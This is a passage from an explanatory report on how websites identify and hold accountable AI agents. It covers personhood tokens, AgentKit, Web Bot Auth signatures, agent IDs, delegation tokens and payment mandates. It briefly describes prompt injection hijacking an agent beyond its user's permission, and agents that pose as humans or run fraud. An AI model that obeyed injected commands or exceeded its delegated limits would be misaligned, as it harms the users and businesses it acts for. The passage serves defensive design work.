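PACT is still a proposal. An email from Trouton (2025) shows that a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group on fraud was discussing it by December 2025, and PACT's developers sketched the current design at a workshop in London in May 2026. The technical work is now called MoLE, and its main document is *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). This is an individual draft from July 2026, meaning that no working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, had adopted it by then. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss it. Mozilla says the whole system still needs a rigorous privacy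 and security analysis.

Of the two designs for rate-limited tokens, ARC was a working-group draft by March 2026, according to the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts*, while the February 2026 version of ACT was still an individual draft.

### Decentralised, anonymous and accountable

In *Moving past bots vs. humans*, Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked client can come back with a new identity. "Log in with" buttons make users accountable but let another company see what they do. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs a central set of rules and someone to enforce them.

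The login buttons are an odd example of decentralisation, since most sites offer logins from only a few large companies. A more basic problem is that "accountable" can mean either that people who misbehave lose something or that others can find out who they are. A site can take away an anonymous user's access by refusing to return her token or by banning her pseudonym, but it can't sue a pseudonym.

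Rescorla and Barnes propose using anonymous credentials for bots. By their account, a site could limit how many requests each bot makes or admit only bots that meet certain conditions, but it couldn't block a particular operator by name or audit what that operator's bot had done.

Decentralisation is also a matter of degree. If a site accepted credentials from any issuer, an attacker could set up an issuer and approve a million fake users. This is Douceur's result again, since somebody has to guarantee that the identities are distinct. If the site instead accepted only 20 issuers that it had reason to trust, an attacker who qualified with all of them would get 20 identities, which is worse than one but much better than a million.

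The trilemma therefore rules out having all three properties at full strength, but a system can have a moderate amount of each. Cloudflare seems to agree in practice, because it says decentralisation is mandatory on the open web and is helping to build a system that it hopes will be private, open and accountable.

### People without an issuer, and the power of those who have one

rud.is (2026) objects that PACT would hurt legitimate visitors who have no relationship with an issuer. The examples include Tor users, people with unusual browsers, security researchers, feed readers and the crawlers that archive the web.

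Mozilla answers that visitors without an Endorsement would be no worse off than today, because they could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. That is true only while sites keep those options. Mozilla itself says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Once most visitors have Credentials, a site will have little reason to maintain CAPTCHAs for the rest and may turn them away.

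Cloudflare concedes the general danger: "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." Its proposed test is whether anyone in the world can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. If approval from certain device makers becomes the only signal that works, Cloudflare says, "we should stop". This is a good test, but the companies that would have to apply it include the makers of the leading browsers and phone operating systems.

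A related worry is that a few issuers could gain too much power. A site that can't see which Anchor vouched for a user has good reason to accept only well-known ones, because a mistake would be hard to trace. Mozilla acknowledges that this could create new gatekeepers, and its scoring system is meant to give smaller Anchors a way to earn trust. Shared Moderators add to the risk, because if one company sets limits for thousands of sites, a user who gets into trouble on one could lose access to all of them. Anonymity would also make it awkward for her to appeal.

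The third objection is token farming, in which people collect tokens to sell them. According to rud.is, the obvious remedy, tying tokens to approved hardware, could bring back Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023. It would have let websites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device, and refuse any they didn't like.

A rate limit is a gentler remedy because it makes farming more expensive without requiring special hardware. If each Credential allows 100 requests an hour, someone who wants to make 100,000 an hour needs a thousand Credentials. That could be a serious cost for a company copying whole websites, but it would make no difference to the false voter in Ohio, who posts only a few times a day.

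### Lending the proof to an agent

So far, the person who holds the credential has also been the one who uses it. In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people pass their proof of being human to an AI agent. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that World calls the result a "human-backed agent". AgentKit works with x402, a system from Coinbase and Cloudflare that agents use to pay, so a website could require an agent to provide money, proof of a human backer, or both.

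World later opened AgentKit to individuals. According to Unchained, a user needs a verified World ID, World's app and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. The user connects their proof through a service called ToolRouter, creates an API key (a long password for software) and links the agent. When a website requires proof, the agent shows that it acts for a unique, verified human without revealing who that person is.

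A product chief at Tools for Humanity compares this to giving the agent "power of attorney", according to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*. The comparison overstates the similarity, because a power of attorney names the person who granted it. A bank clerk with doubts can call that person, but a website that receives an anonymous proof has nobody to call. If an agent causes serious damage, the victim may want to sue its principal, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential doesn't identify one.

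Lending a credential to an agent also changes what the proof means. A website may reasonably conclude that a human is present when a person uses her own credential, but when an agent uses it, the website can conclude only that a human linked the agent at some point. She may be watching every step or may have forgotten that the agent exists.

For some purposes, proof of personhood is enough. If a concert venue allows four tickets per person, it doesn't matter whether a fan clicks "buy" herself or sends an agent. If she sends 50 agents, all linked to the same World ID, the venue can recognise them as one customer and sell her only four tickets. Free trials and other limited offers work the same way. Adler and colleagues add that a site could suspend a credential whose agents misbehave, which would give its holder a reason to supervise them.

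They also expect honest people to link their agents voluntarily, which would make unlinked agents look suspicious. That would put some pressure on bad actors, but just as much on anyone who objects to an iris scan.

For other purposes, lending a proof to an agent does harm. A dating site that asks for proof of personhood wants its members to meet people. If a member verifies himself and then lets an agent talk to other members for him, the badge makes the deception more convincing. The site could ban agents, but Adler and colleagues admit it would have trouble catching them. It would have to rely on clues such as a member being online at every hour of the day.

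AgentKit could also make renting easier. Instead of giving a stranger her phone, the owner of a World ID could link his agent to her ID, and websites would receive the same proof as if the agent were her own. The privacy protections make this hard to detect, because an issuer that can't follow a credential from site to site won't notice that it is suddenly being used on 500 of them. Each site could still limit what the agent does there.

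PACT avoids part of this problem because it isn't meant to show that a person is present. Under the draft by Schlesinger and colleagues, an agent can use its owner's Credential, and a site can't tell from the Credential which of them is visiting. If the agent breaks the rules, the owner loses access. The draft also allows agents to have their own Anchors, so that sites could treat them differently from people. But an operator who wanted his agent to pass as human could have it use his Credential instead.

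The man behind the Ohio account could get a World ID honestly by having his iris scanned in his own country. He could then link the agent to it and truthfully prove that a unique human is behind the account, but the proof wouldn't show that he lives abroad. To create a thousand false voters on a site that allowed one account per person, he would need about a thousand people willing to lend him their IDs.

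The food bank in Columbus isn't a person, so one of its employees would have to link the agent to her own World ID. People asking about opening hours would then know that a human was behind the answers, but not that she worked for the food bank, and the proof might stop working when she left. The food bank would need a form of delegation that names it to show that the agent acts on its behalf.

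## Signed requests: how an agent proves who operates it

A site owner needs to know whose software is visiting before checking whether an agent acts for the food bank in Columbus. Site owners had this problem long before AI agents, because search engines and other companies send out programs called crawlers to read the web. Site owners have mostly identified crawlers by their names and network addresses.

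An agent gives its name in the User-Agent header, a labelled line of text that software sends with each request for a page to state what it is. The name is only self-declared, and according to the guide *web-bot-auth*, anyone can fake it with one line of code. The header also causes trouble for honest agents. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent using the Chromium browser may need to send Chromium's name so that pages display properly, even though its operator also wants sites to recognise it as an agent.

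IP addresses are harder to fake. An operator can publish a list of the addresses its agents use, and a site can check each visitor's address against the list. But many operators rent servers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and may publish its own list of them. A site then has little evidence of who is using them. Operators can buy their own addresses, but these are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. The lists also go out of date when operators move their servers.

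An operator could instead agree on a password with every site. That might work for a few business partners but not for the whole web, and each site that stored the password would be another place to steal it from.

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, want agents to sign their requests. Their system, Web Bot Auth, is a draft internet standard that uses the same kind of key pair as the camera in Ohio.

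### Signing a request

Suppose the food bank asks its agent to look at a grocery wholesaler's stock page. A company called Helper, which owns the domain helper.example, operates the agent. Under the September 2026 draft, the steps would run as follows:

1. Helper creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory, a short file on its own domain. The draft reserves a fixed location for this file, so sites know where to look.
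2. Before each request, the agent chooses which parts to sign. They must include the wholesaler's domain and Helper's address, along with the times when the signature starts and expires.
3. The agent signs those parts with Helper's private key and adds three headers to the request.
4. The wholesaler's site reads Helper's address from the request and fetches the directory. It keeps a copy so that it doesn't have to fetch the file every time.
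5. The site finds the right public key and checks the signature and the expiry time.

A company that handles the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do the last two steps on its behalf. The request might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `GET /stock HTTP/1.1` | The agent asks to read the page called "stock". |
| `Host: wholesaler.example` | This is the site it is asking. |
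| `Signature-Agent: sig="helper.example"` | The public keys are at this address. (A real request gives the full address, starting with "https".) |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The signature covers the method (GET), the site's domain, the page and the Signature-Agent line above. |
| `;created=1796126400` | The agent signed at noon UTC on 1 December 2026, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. |
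| `;expires=1796126460` | The signature expires one minute later. |
| `;keyid="NFcWBst6..."` | This hash of the public key shows which key in the directory to use. |
| `;tag="web-bot-auth"` | The agent made this signature for Web Bot Auth and not for some other system. |
| `Signature: sig=:jdq0SqOw...:` | This is the signature itself. |

The five parts from "Signature-Input" to "tag" form a single header. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig" links the three headers. If anyone changes "stock" to "orders" in transit, the signature check fails.

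The site has to look up each stored key by both its key ID and the address given in the request. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on his own domain, wait for the wholesaler's site to store a copy, and then sign a request with that key while giving Helper's address. A site that searched by key ID alone would find the attacker's key and wrongly attribute the request to Helper. Helper would have no way to notice, because the site would never contact Helper's directory.

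Sometimes the site can't complete the check, for example because Helper's server is down. Meunier and Major recommend calling such a request "unverified" and treating it as neither valid nor invalid. Otherwise, a fault at Helper would make all its agents look like impostors.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check passes, someone who held a key from Helper's directory signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

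The signature ties a request only to a web address and doesn't establish who the operator is. The site needs some other reason to connect that address with a company it knows, because a fraudster could register a lookalike domain, as with Bluesky's domain usernames.

Even if the wholesaler knows and trusts Helper, it doesn't learn who the principal is. Helper might use one key for thousands of customers, so the food bank and a ticket tout would look the same to it. This is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major leave out delegation and the authentication of human users, and they recommend that a key represent a company or role, because sites could use a personal key to track its owner.

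The signature also doesn't show the purpose of the visit. The food bank may want to buy rice and a rival wholesaler may want to copy every price, but both would send the same request for the stock page. The signature doesn't identify the AI model either. Helper could switch to a cheaper, less careful model and keep using its key, and the wholesaler would see no difference.

The agent may not be following its principal's instructions. An attacker can hide commands in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may obey. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a hijacked agent won't stay within the permission its user gave it. Its signatures will still be valid, because the attacker didn't need the key to take control of the agent's behaviour.

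Browserbase runs browsers that agents control remotely. When it adopted Web Bot Auth, it said it would be able to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. The cryptography can show that Browserbase made the assertion, but not that the assertion is true. Browserbase also compared the system to a passport. The comparison is apt, since a passport isn't evidence of the traveller's intentions either.

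Remote browsers add another party to the request. If the food bank's agent used one, Helper could sign the request and the browser company could add a second signature covering Helper's. The wholesaler would then know that the browser company had forwarded a request with Helper's signature on it, but not whether Helper had authorised the company to act on its behalf.

### Stolen keys, copied requests and dishonest operators

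A thief who copies Helper's private key can sign requests as Helper from anywhere. Helper should remove the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. Helper keeps its reputation, because sites recognise its address and not a particular key. But each site will accept the stolen key until it next refreshes its copy of the directory. In Meunier and Major's example, a copy lasts a day (86,400 seconds).

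The draft includes no way to revoke a key, and Helper can't warn sites through the protocol. Meunier and Major describe short-lived signatures as the only faster remedy. Those help against someone who has copied a signature, but someone who has stolen the key can still make new signatures.

If a directory fails to load, sites must not discard the keys they have stored, because a brief outage would then cut off honest agents. A thief who knocked Helper's directory offline might therefore be able to use the stolen key for longer. Helper could limit the damage by telling sites to refresh their copies every few minutes, but they would then contact its server much more often.

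Copying a request is easier than stealing a key. In a replay attack, someone obtains a signed request and sends it again before it expires. The attacker might be a dishonest company that passes traffic between the agent and the site. The wholesaler could also keep a copy, but it wouldn't work anywhere else because the signature includes the wholesaler's domain.

How much an attacker can do with a copied signature depends on what the signature covers. The draft lets an agent sign only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent line. Someone who copied such a signature from a request to read the stock page could attach it to an order for 500 sacks of rice from the same wholesaler. The signature in the table also covers the method and the page, so a copy would only let someone read the stock page again.

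For an order, the agent would also need to sign a hash of the order's contents, or an attacker could change 5 sacks to 500. Meunier and Major don't require this, because most automated requests only read pages. They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for anything involving money.

A site can also ask the agent to include a nonce, a random number used only once, and reject any nonce it has seen before. The draft leaves this choice to each site. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, last updated on 24 August 2026, recommends including a nonce but states that Cloudflare doesn't check it. Instead, it advises setting a short expiry time and suggests a minute is often enough. A short expiry time makes replay harder, but a program can still send a copied request many times in a minute.

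A dishonest operator can create its own key, so it doesn't need to steal or copy anything. *Web Bot Auth says 'real agent.' AgentLair says 'real operator behind it.'* (Pico, 2026) reports that AgentLair, which sells identity services for agents, took six hours to add support for Web Bot Auth. A spammer could presumably do it just as quickly, and could move to a new address if sites blocked the first one.

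Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". That aim is reasonable as long as sites don't treat a signature from an unknown address as evidence of good behavior. Helper benefits from signing because sites can keep a record of how its agents have behaved. A new address has no such record, so the spammer gains little by signing.

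The agent posing as an Ohio voter has even less reason to sign. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide.

### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* introduced Cloudflare's category of "signed agents" in late August. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two remote-browser services, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

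On 14 October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on purchases by AI agents. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to help shops tell approved agents from malicious bots.

The *web-bot-auth* guide reports that OpenAI signs requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent, and that Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. It lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel among the services that check signatures. Google added signature checking to its Cloud Fraud Defense product in May 2026, according to Pico. These announcements show that large companies are willing to use the system, but not what share of agents sign their requests.

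The standard is behind schedule. The IETF set up a working group in October 2025, and the group was due to send its specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026. On 1 September, the draft by Meunier and Major was still a working-group document, and the IETF's records didn't show the steering group reviewing it. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

Companies that adopted the system early now have to deal with changes to the draft. The Signature-Agent header used to contain only an address, but the current draft also requires a label, such as the "sig" in the table. According to Cloudflare's August documentation, its checker rejects the newer form, so the wholesaler's example request would fail there even though it follows the draft. Until the standard is finished, operators may have to send different headers to different checkers.

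The IETF's discussions have also moved beyond signatures. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes identifying agents as a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, where several groups were working on parts of the problem. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what identifying them means for the people they act for. The first question is useful because the reasons differ. A site that wants to slow down a crawler making too many requests only needs to recognise it next time, while a shop with a disputed order needs to find somebody who will pay.

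### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Someone has to decide which signers to trust, and Cloudflare does this for many websites. When it introduced signed agents, it required that end users direct the agent, that the service running it sign the agent's requests with Web Bot Auth, and that the agent comply with Cloudflare's policy.

Cloudflare has since merged this category into its broader list of verified bots. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets out two requirements for the list:

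- **Honest identification.** The bot or agent must identify itself in a way that Cloudflare can check. A Web Bot Auth signature qualifies, but so does a published list of IP addresses combined with a stable User-Agent name, or a lookup that connects an IP address to the operator's domain.
- **Acceptable behaviour.** It must keep to a reasonable rate of requests and obey robots.txt, the file in which a site states what automated visitors may read. Cloudflare must not have seen it attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

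Operators apply to join Cloudflare's list through a form. Cloudflare can later remove a service if, for example, its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or it leaves security flaws unpatched. A place on the list is therefore a signal about the agent's conduct, attested by Cloudflare. The signature alone meets only the first requirement.

Cloudflare also labels each entry "direct" or "intermediary". A direct bot, such as a search engine's crawler, has a single operator that decides what it does. An intermediary, such as Helper's agent, acts for many users. According to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*, the former signed agents now belong to the intermediary group.

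The label is useful because a site may trust Helper but not all of Helper's customers. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now act against only one user of a shared agent. This requires an identifier for each user.

### Does the list make Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures but objects to Cloudflare's list of accepted agents. To be listed, operators must apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic. If their traffic goes quiet, Cloudflare removes them until it resumes. A new or specialised agent could therefore send honest, signed requests and still be left off the list. If many sites admit only listed agents, it may never generate enough traffic to qualify.

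Agent Community sees a commercial motive, because sites get the most from the system if they use Cloudflare to check signatures, set rules and analyse traffic, which makes it harder for them to leave. Cloudflare also has an interest as an operator, since it sells its own remote-browser service and placed it in the signed-agent category. When Cloudflare rejects an application, its dashboard doesn't give the reason, so the applicant has to ask customer support.

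Nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to use Web Bot Auth. Helper can publish a key without registering anywhere, and the wholesaler can fetch it and check the signature itself. Amazon, Google and Vercel offer their own checks. The draft also lets anyone publish a list of operators' directory addresses, and sites can fetch the keys directly from those addresses. Cloudflare's customers can still set their own rules for automated visitors. Neither of the two requirements in Cloudflare's current policy mentions traffic volume.

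Some kind of list is also necessary, because a spammer can easily get a valid signature. Agent Community concedes that Cloudflare's selection works as quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but considers it gatekeeping for the wider web.

Both sides have a point. The protocol is open, but an operator can't easily take a good reputation from one network to another. The draft deliberately provides no way for sites to share their assessments of an agent. Most small businesses won't compile their own lists, so they will probably rely on whatever their web provider recommends. That gives the provider a lot of power, even if its customers can overrule it.

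Cloudflare could reduce the problem without admitting bad agents. It could publish any traffic thresholds it uses, give reasons for rejections and let a new agent make a small number of requests while it builds a record. An independent body could hear appeals, especially from companies that compete with Cloudflare's own products. More lists from other providers would also help, though a small operator might then have to meet the requirements of several providers instead of one.

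Operators that don't want to identify themselves need a different system, as Meunier and Major say. The anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes propose are one candidate.

### Does intent matter more than identity?

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, accepts that the web's new identity systems will show site owners who is visiting, but argues that they won't show whether to let the visitor in. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) makes the same point about signatures, since a verified agent can still be doing something the site doesn't want.

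DataDome, which sells software for detecting abusive agents, gives the example of a verified agent that suddenly sends rapid requests to a shop's checkout and tries different payment methods. It then probes parts of the site unrelated to its original task. Its credentials remain valid throughout, so a site that checks only identity would let it continue. Software that monitors behaviour could stop that session without blocking other agents from the same operator.

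The example is a good argument for checking more than the signature. But DataDome's software can only infer intent from unusual behaviour, and the inference can be wrong. A customer whose card keeps failing may also try several payment methods in a row. The software could miss the false voter's agent, because posting a photograph with a caption looks ordinary.

Meunier and Major suggest that an agent might state its purpose in a signed header. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a protocol from the company Skyfire that can also carry an agent's intent. A signature would prevent anyone else from altering the statement, but the statement would still be only a declared signal. There is also no common vocabulary for such statements. TinyFish notes that networks instead classify automated traffic by what it does, and that one provider blocks agents and AI-training crawlers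 by default on new sites' pages with advertisements. Under that rule, the food bank's agent could lose access to a page because of its category, regardless of its purpose.

Reyzelman is right that a site ultimately wants to know whether a request will do harm. But the site still needs to know who is making the request, because it judges intent partly from past behaviour, and it can't keep a record of a visitor it doesn't recognise. If Helper's agents say they are comparing prices and then copy the whole catalogue, the wholesaler can hold that against Helper next time. If the agents were unsigned, they might return an hour later from different IP addresses and be treated as new visitors.

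A site can also limit what a visitor can do without guessing its motives. Loosemore recommends that organisations check the operator's signature, then check what the user permitted, and then apply their own limits, which might include a spending cap, a fresh request for the user's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These limits work even when an unsigned agent uses a customer's ordinary browser. If the wholesaler phoned the food bank before accepting any order above $500, it could stop a hijacked agent from buying 500 sacks of rice, even if it never learned who had hijacked the agent or why.

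This works well for orders and payments, where the harmful step is usually easy to identify and often reversible. It is much less useful for a social network, because the false voter does harm with a single post, which people may have read and shared before anyone thinks to remove it.

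## Tying an agent to the person or firm it acts for

Helper's signature shows the wholesaler which company runs an agent, but Helper may run agents for millions of people. If one of them uses an agent to test stolen card numbers, the wholesaler can either block every agent from Helper, including the food bank's, or keep serving the thief.

Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes a general rule for agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which take a person's instructions but usually run on the operator's computers. A website receives requests from those computers and has no direct contact with the person. Rijo reports that the paper lists 14 problems for websites. For example, a shop may lose money on a disputed order, and a publisher may earn nothing when an agent reads an article because nobody sees the advertisements.

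Like agents, VPNs come between a user and a website, but a website could ask the user to switch the VPN off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, though it doesn't say what share of traffic they account for now or when they will make up most of it.

Under its Intermediation Principle, the business relationship between users and websites, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A website should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who sends an agent, just as if the user had visited directly. The agent and its operator should be accountable too, because an agent can do things no person could, such as work day and night on many tasks at once.

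This seems fair for shops, which usually already know their customers. But people can read many news sites without giving a name, and by the same principle a site shouldn't learn more about its readers just because they sent an agent. Cloudflare sells its services to websites, so it has less reason to stress this limit.

The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare hasn't named the members.

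### Blocking one user of a shared agent

Cloudflare already offers websites a partial remedy called the Hashed User ID. If a customer logs in to the wholesaler's site through Helper's agent as "fastrice", Cloudflare converts the username into an opaque code, such as 7f3a, that is unique to that site. Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username, according to Lee in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*.

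The code stays the same at every login, whatever IP address the agent uses. If an agent using code 7f3a starts testing stolen cards, the wholesaler can block that code and keep serving Helper's other customers. Lee reasons that attackers can easily change IP addresses but must work harder to create credible new accounts. How much harder depends on what the site requires at sign-up, since an attacker can pass some phone checks for a few cents.

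The method covers only users who log in. An agent that copies a public price list without an account has no username to hash. Each website also gets different codes, so a ban on one site doesn't carry over to others. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes the feature as opt-in and available in early access to large customers of its bot-management service.

The code doesn't show whether the user or an agent is logged in. Lee gives the example of an account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. That would be strong evidence of a stolen password if the user were a person, but it might be normal for an agent service with servers in all three cities.

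Mistaking an agent for its user can also cause harm when nobody is dishonest. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested human review of the video.

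### What an agent ID records

An agent ID would identify an agent separately from its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the ID to an instance, which is an agent at work for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. The food bank and a ticket tout might use the same software from Helper, but their agents would have different IDs. A site could then stop the tout's agent without stopping the food bank's.

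At a minimum, the ID is a unique identifier, with cryptography to prevent others from faking it. It could also include:

- **A description of the system**, such as its abilities and known weaknesses.
- **Certificates**, in which an auditor or someone else vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive information and how much it may do without human approval.
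- **A link to a legal identity**, which could be a person or a company. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a car's licence plate. The name doesn't have to be public.

The certificates are only as reliable as the organisation that issues them. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want the seal.

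The identifier is most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent preparing to defraud a charity creates three sub-agents. One collects the names of the charity's staff, another registers a similar web address, and the third sends emails from that address. The operator of each website involved may see nothing suspicious. If the IDs of all three sub-agents link to the agent that created them, an investigator can tell that their actions were part of the same fraud.

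Existing identifiers do a poor job of tying an agent to the person or firm it acts for. Several users can share an IP address, and the access tokens that websites give to apps usually work with only one service. But agent IDs help only if many sites ask for them and keep records. Criminals can also steal an ID, or use it to pick out an agent worth attacking.

### A train ticket for at most €80

An ID identifies an agent but doesn't show what its user has allowed it to do. That requires delegation, a verifiable statement that a person or firm has allowed an agent to do certain things within stated limits. South and colleagues build their version of delegation on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons and the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar.

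Suppose Anna, in Cologne, wants Helper's agent to buy her a train ticket to Berlin for at most €80, before Friday. The chain of permission could work as follows, with each token being a short signed record:

1. Anna logs in to an OpenID provider, a company that confirms users' identities to other sites. It signs a **user ID token** with information about her.
2. She registers Helper's agent with the provider. The **agent-ID token** carries the agent's identifier and can describe its abilities and limitations.
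3. She signs a **delegation token**, which contains hashes of the other two. It allows one ticket from Cologne to Berlin for at most €80 and expires at midnight on Thursday. It also gives an address where a site can check whether she has cancelled it.
4. Helper's agent passes the booking to an agent from Railfinder, a company that specialises in trains. It signs a second delegation token that contains a hash of Anna's and names Railfinder's agent. This one allows only €75, to leave money for a seat reservation, and expires at 6 pm on Wednesday.
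5. Railfinder's agent signs the order with its own key and sends it to the railway's site with all the tokens.

In South and colleagues' looser version of the fourth step, the first agent would describe the job and its limits in plain language, and the second would reply with a structured version for the user or the first agent to approve. Putting the approved version into a signed token lets the railway check it too.

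The railway verifies every signature and confirms that the hashes match, so nobody can attach Anna's permission to a different agent. It then applies the strictest limits in the chain, which are €75 rather than €80 and the earlier deadline of Wednesday at 6 pm.

| Order | Railway's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €74 on Wednesday at noon | Accepts | The order is within every limit. |
| €78 on Wednesday at noon | Refuses | Anna allows €80, but Railfinder's agent may spend only €75. |
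| €74 on Wednesday at 8 pm | Refuses | The second delegation token has expired. |
| €90, with a second token that allows €95 | Refuses | Helper's agent can't pass on more than Anna gave it. |
| €74, from a stranger's agent with copied tokens | Refuses | The stranger's agent doesn't have Railfinder's private key. |
| €74, after Anna has cancelled her permission | Refuses | The railway finds the cancellation when it checks. |
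| A second ticket for €74 | Refuses | Anna allowed one, and the railway has a record of selling it. |

After the sale, the railway has the order, the tokens and the time of purchase. If Anna complains that the ticket is for the wrong day, this record helps settle who made the mistake. If her token specified Monday and the railway sold a ticket for Tuesday, the railway should have refused the order. If the token gave no date, the mistake happened earlier, and the logs at Helper and Railfinder may show where.

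The record could also matter in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be bound by what their representative does if an outsider reasonably believed that they had authorised it. South and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how courts will apply such rules to AI agents, but a signed permission gives a court stronger evidence of what was authorised than appearances do. A tribunal has already held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible.

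### Turning a request into limits

Anna is unlikely to write her limits in code. South and colleagues suggest that she state them in ordinary language, have a language model convert them into structured rules, and check the rules before signing.

Even her short request could be misread. "Before Friday" might mean that the agent should buy the ticket before Friday or that she has to travel before Friday. The model has to use one meaning, and she might not notice if it is the wrong one. The risk grows with longer permissions, which take more effort to check.

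South and colleagues recommend controlling an agent mainly by limiting which accounts, files and websites it can reach, because ordinary software can enforce these limits exactly. For example, software can easily restrict the agent to the railway's site, but a rule that it must find "a sensible connection" is harder to enforce, so it can only guide the agent.

However, Anna may have to approve the agent separately at each service, and the OpenID provider may be able to track the agent from site to site. South and colleagues consider it more private for the agent to carry signed credentials itself, but OpenID Connect already has widely used software for tasks such as renewing and cancelling permissions.

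### Payment mandates

The railway can enforce Anna's limits only on its own site. If Railfinder's agent takes the same tokens to a second railway, it has no record of the first sale, and Anna could pay for two tickets at €74 each. Her bank would see both payments, so it is better placed to enforce a limit on the total.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with Mastercard, American Express and PayPal among its partners, brings payment companies into the chain through signed permissions called mandates. In the original version, if Anna is there to approve the purchase, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact ticket and price. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions such as the route, price limit and deadline. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent took part.

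A delegation token is more flexible than a mandate, since it can also let an agent read a calendar or send a message. A mandate covers only a purchase, but that makes it easier to check and gives the shop and the bank a common record in a dispute. It also records the customer's agreement to a particular purchase, which a shop can't infer from the signed requests that Visa and Mastercard use to help it recognise approved agents.

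The cart mandate gives Anna the most control because she sees what she is buying, but it also saves her the least time. If she wants the agent to watch for a cheap fare overnight, she needs an intent mandate and has to accept that the agent may buy something she wouldn't have chosen.

Gupta (2026) reports in *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents* that the company's new tools also aim to give agents both an identity and spending limits. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says agents need "a face" online.

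### Splitting the owner's identity between two agencies

The railway may need Anna's name only if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities of agents' owners and disclose them when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

China has built a national system that splits the information linking an agent to its user between two government agencies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method split-knowledge binding. A user proves her identity once to a service operated by the Ministry of Public Security. She then registers each agent's public key and accepts a credential that links that agent to a pseudonym. The State Information Center keeps the link between agent and pseudonym but doesn't know who the user is, while the ministry knows who she is but not which agents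 are hers. The platforms and shops that deal with the agent have neither piece of information.

If the agent defrauds a shop, a legal authority has to compel the State Information Center to connect the agent to the pseudonym, and the ministry to connect the pseudonym to the user.

He and colleagues argue that victims have a legal remedy only if an action can be reliably traced to a legal person. Monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are useful, but someone can observe every step of an anonymous agent's fraud and still have nobody to sue. They are right about lawsuits, but a shop that can reverse an order may not need to sue.

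Tracing an action to the agent's owner has to start with the action, so the agent presents a signed proof with each request to a service that requires accountability. If the user or the authorities cancel the agent's credential, the cancellation takes effect the next time a service checks the credential. Services that don't require accountability may accept requests without proof, and those requests leave no trail to the owner.

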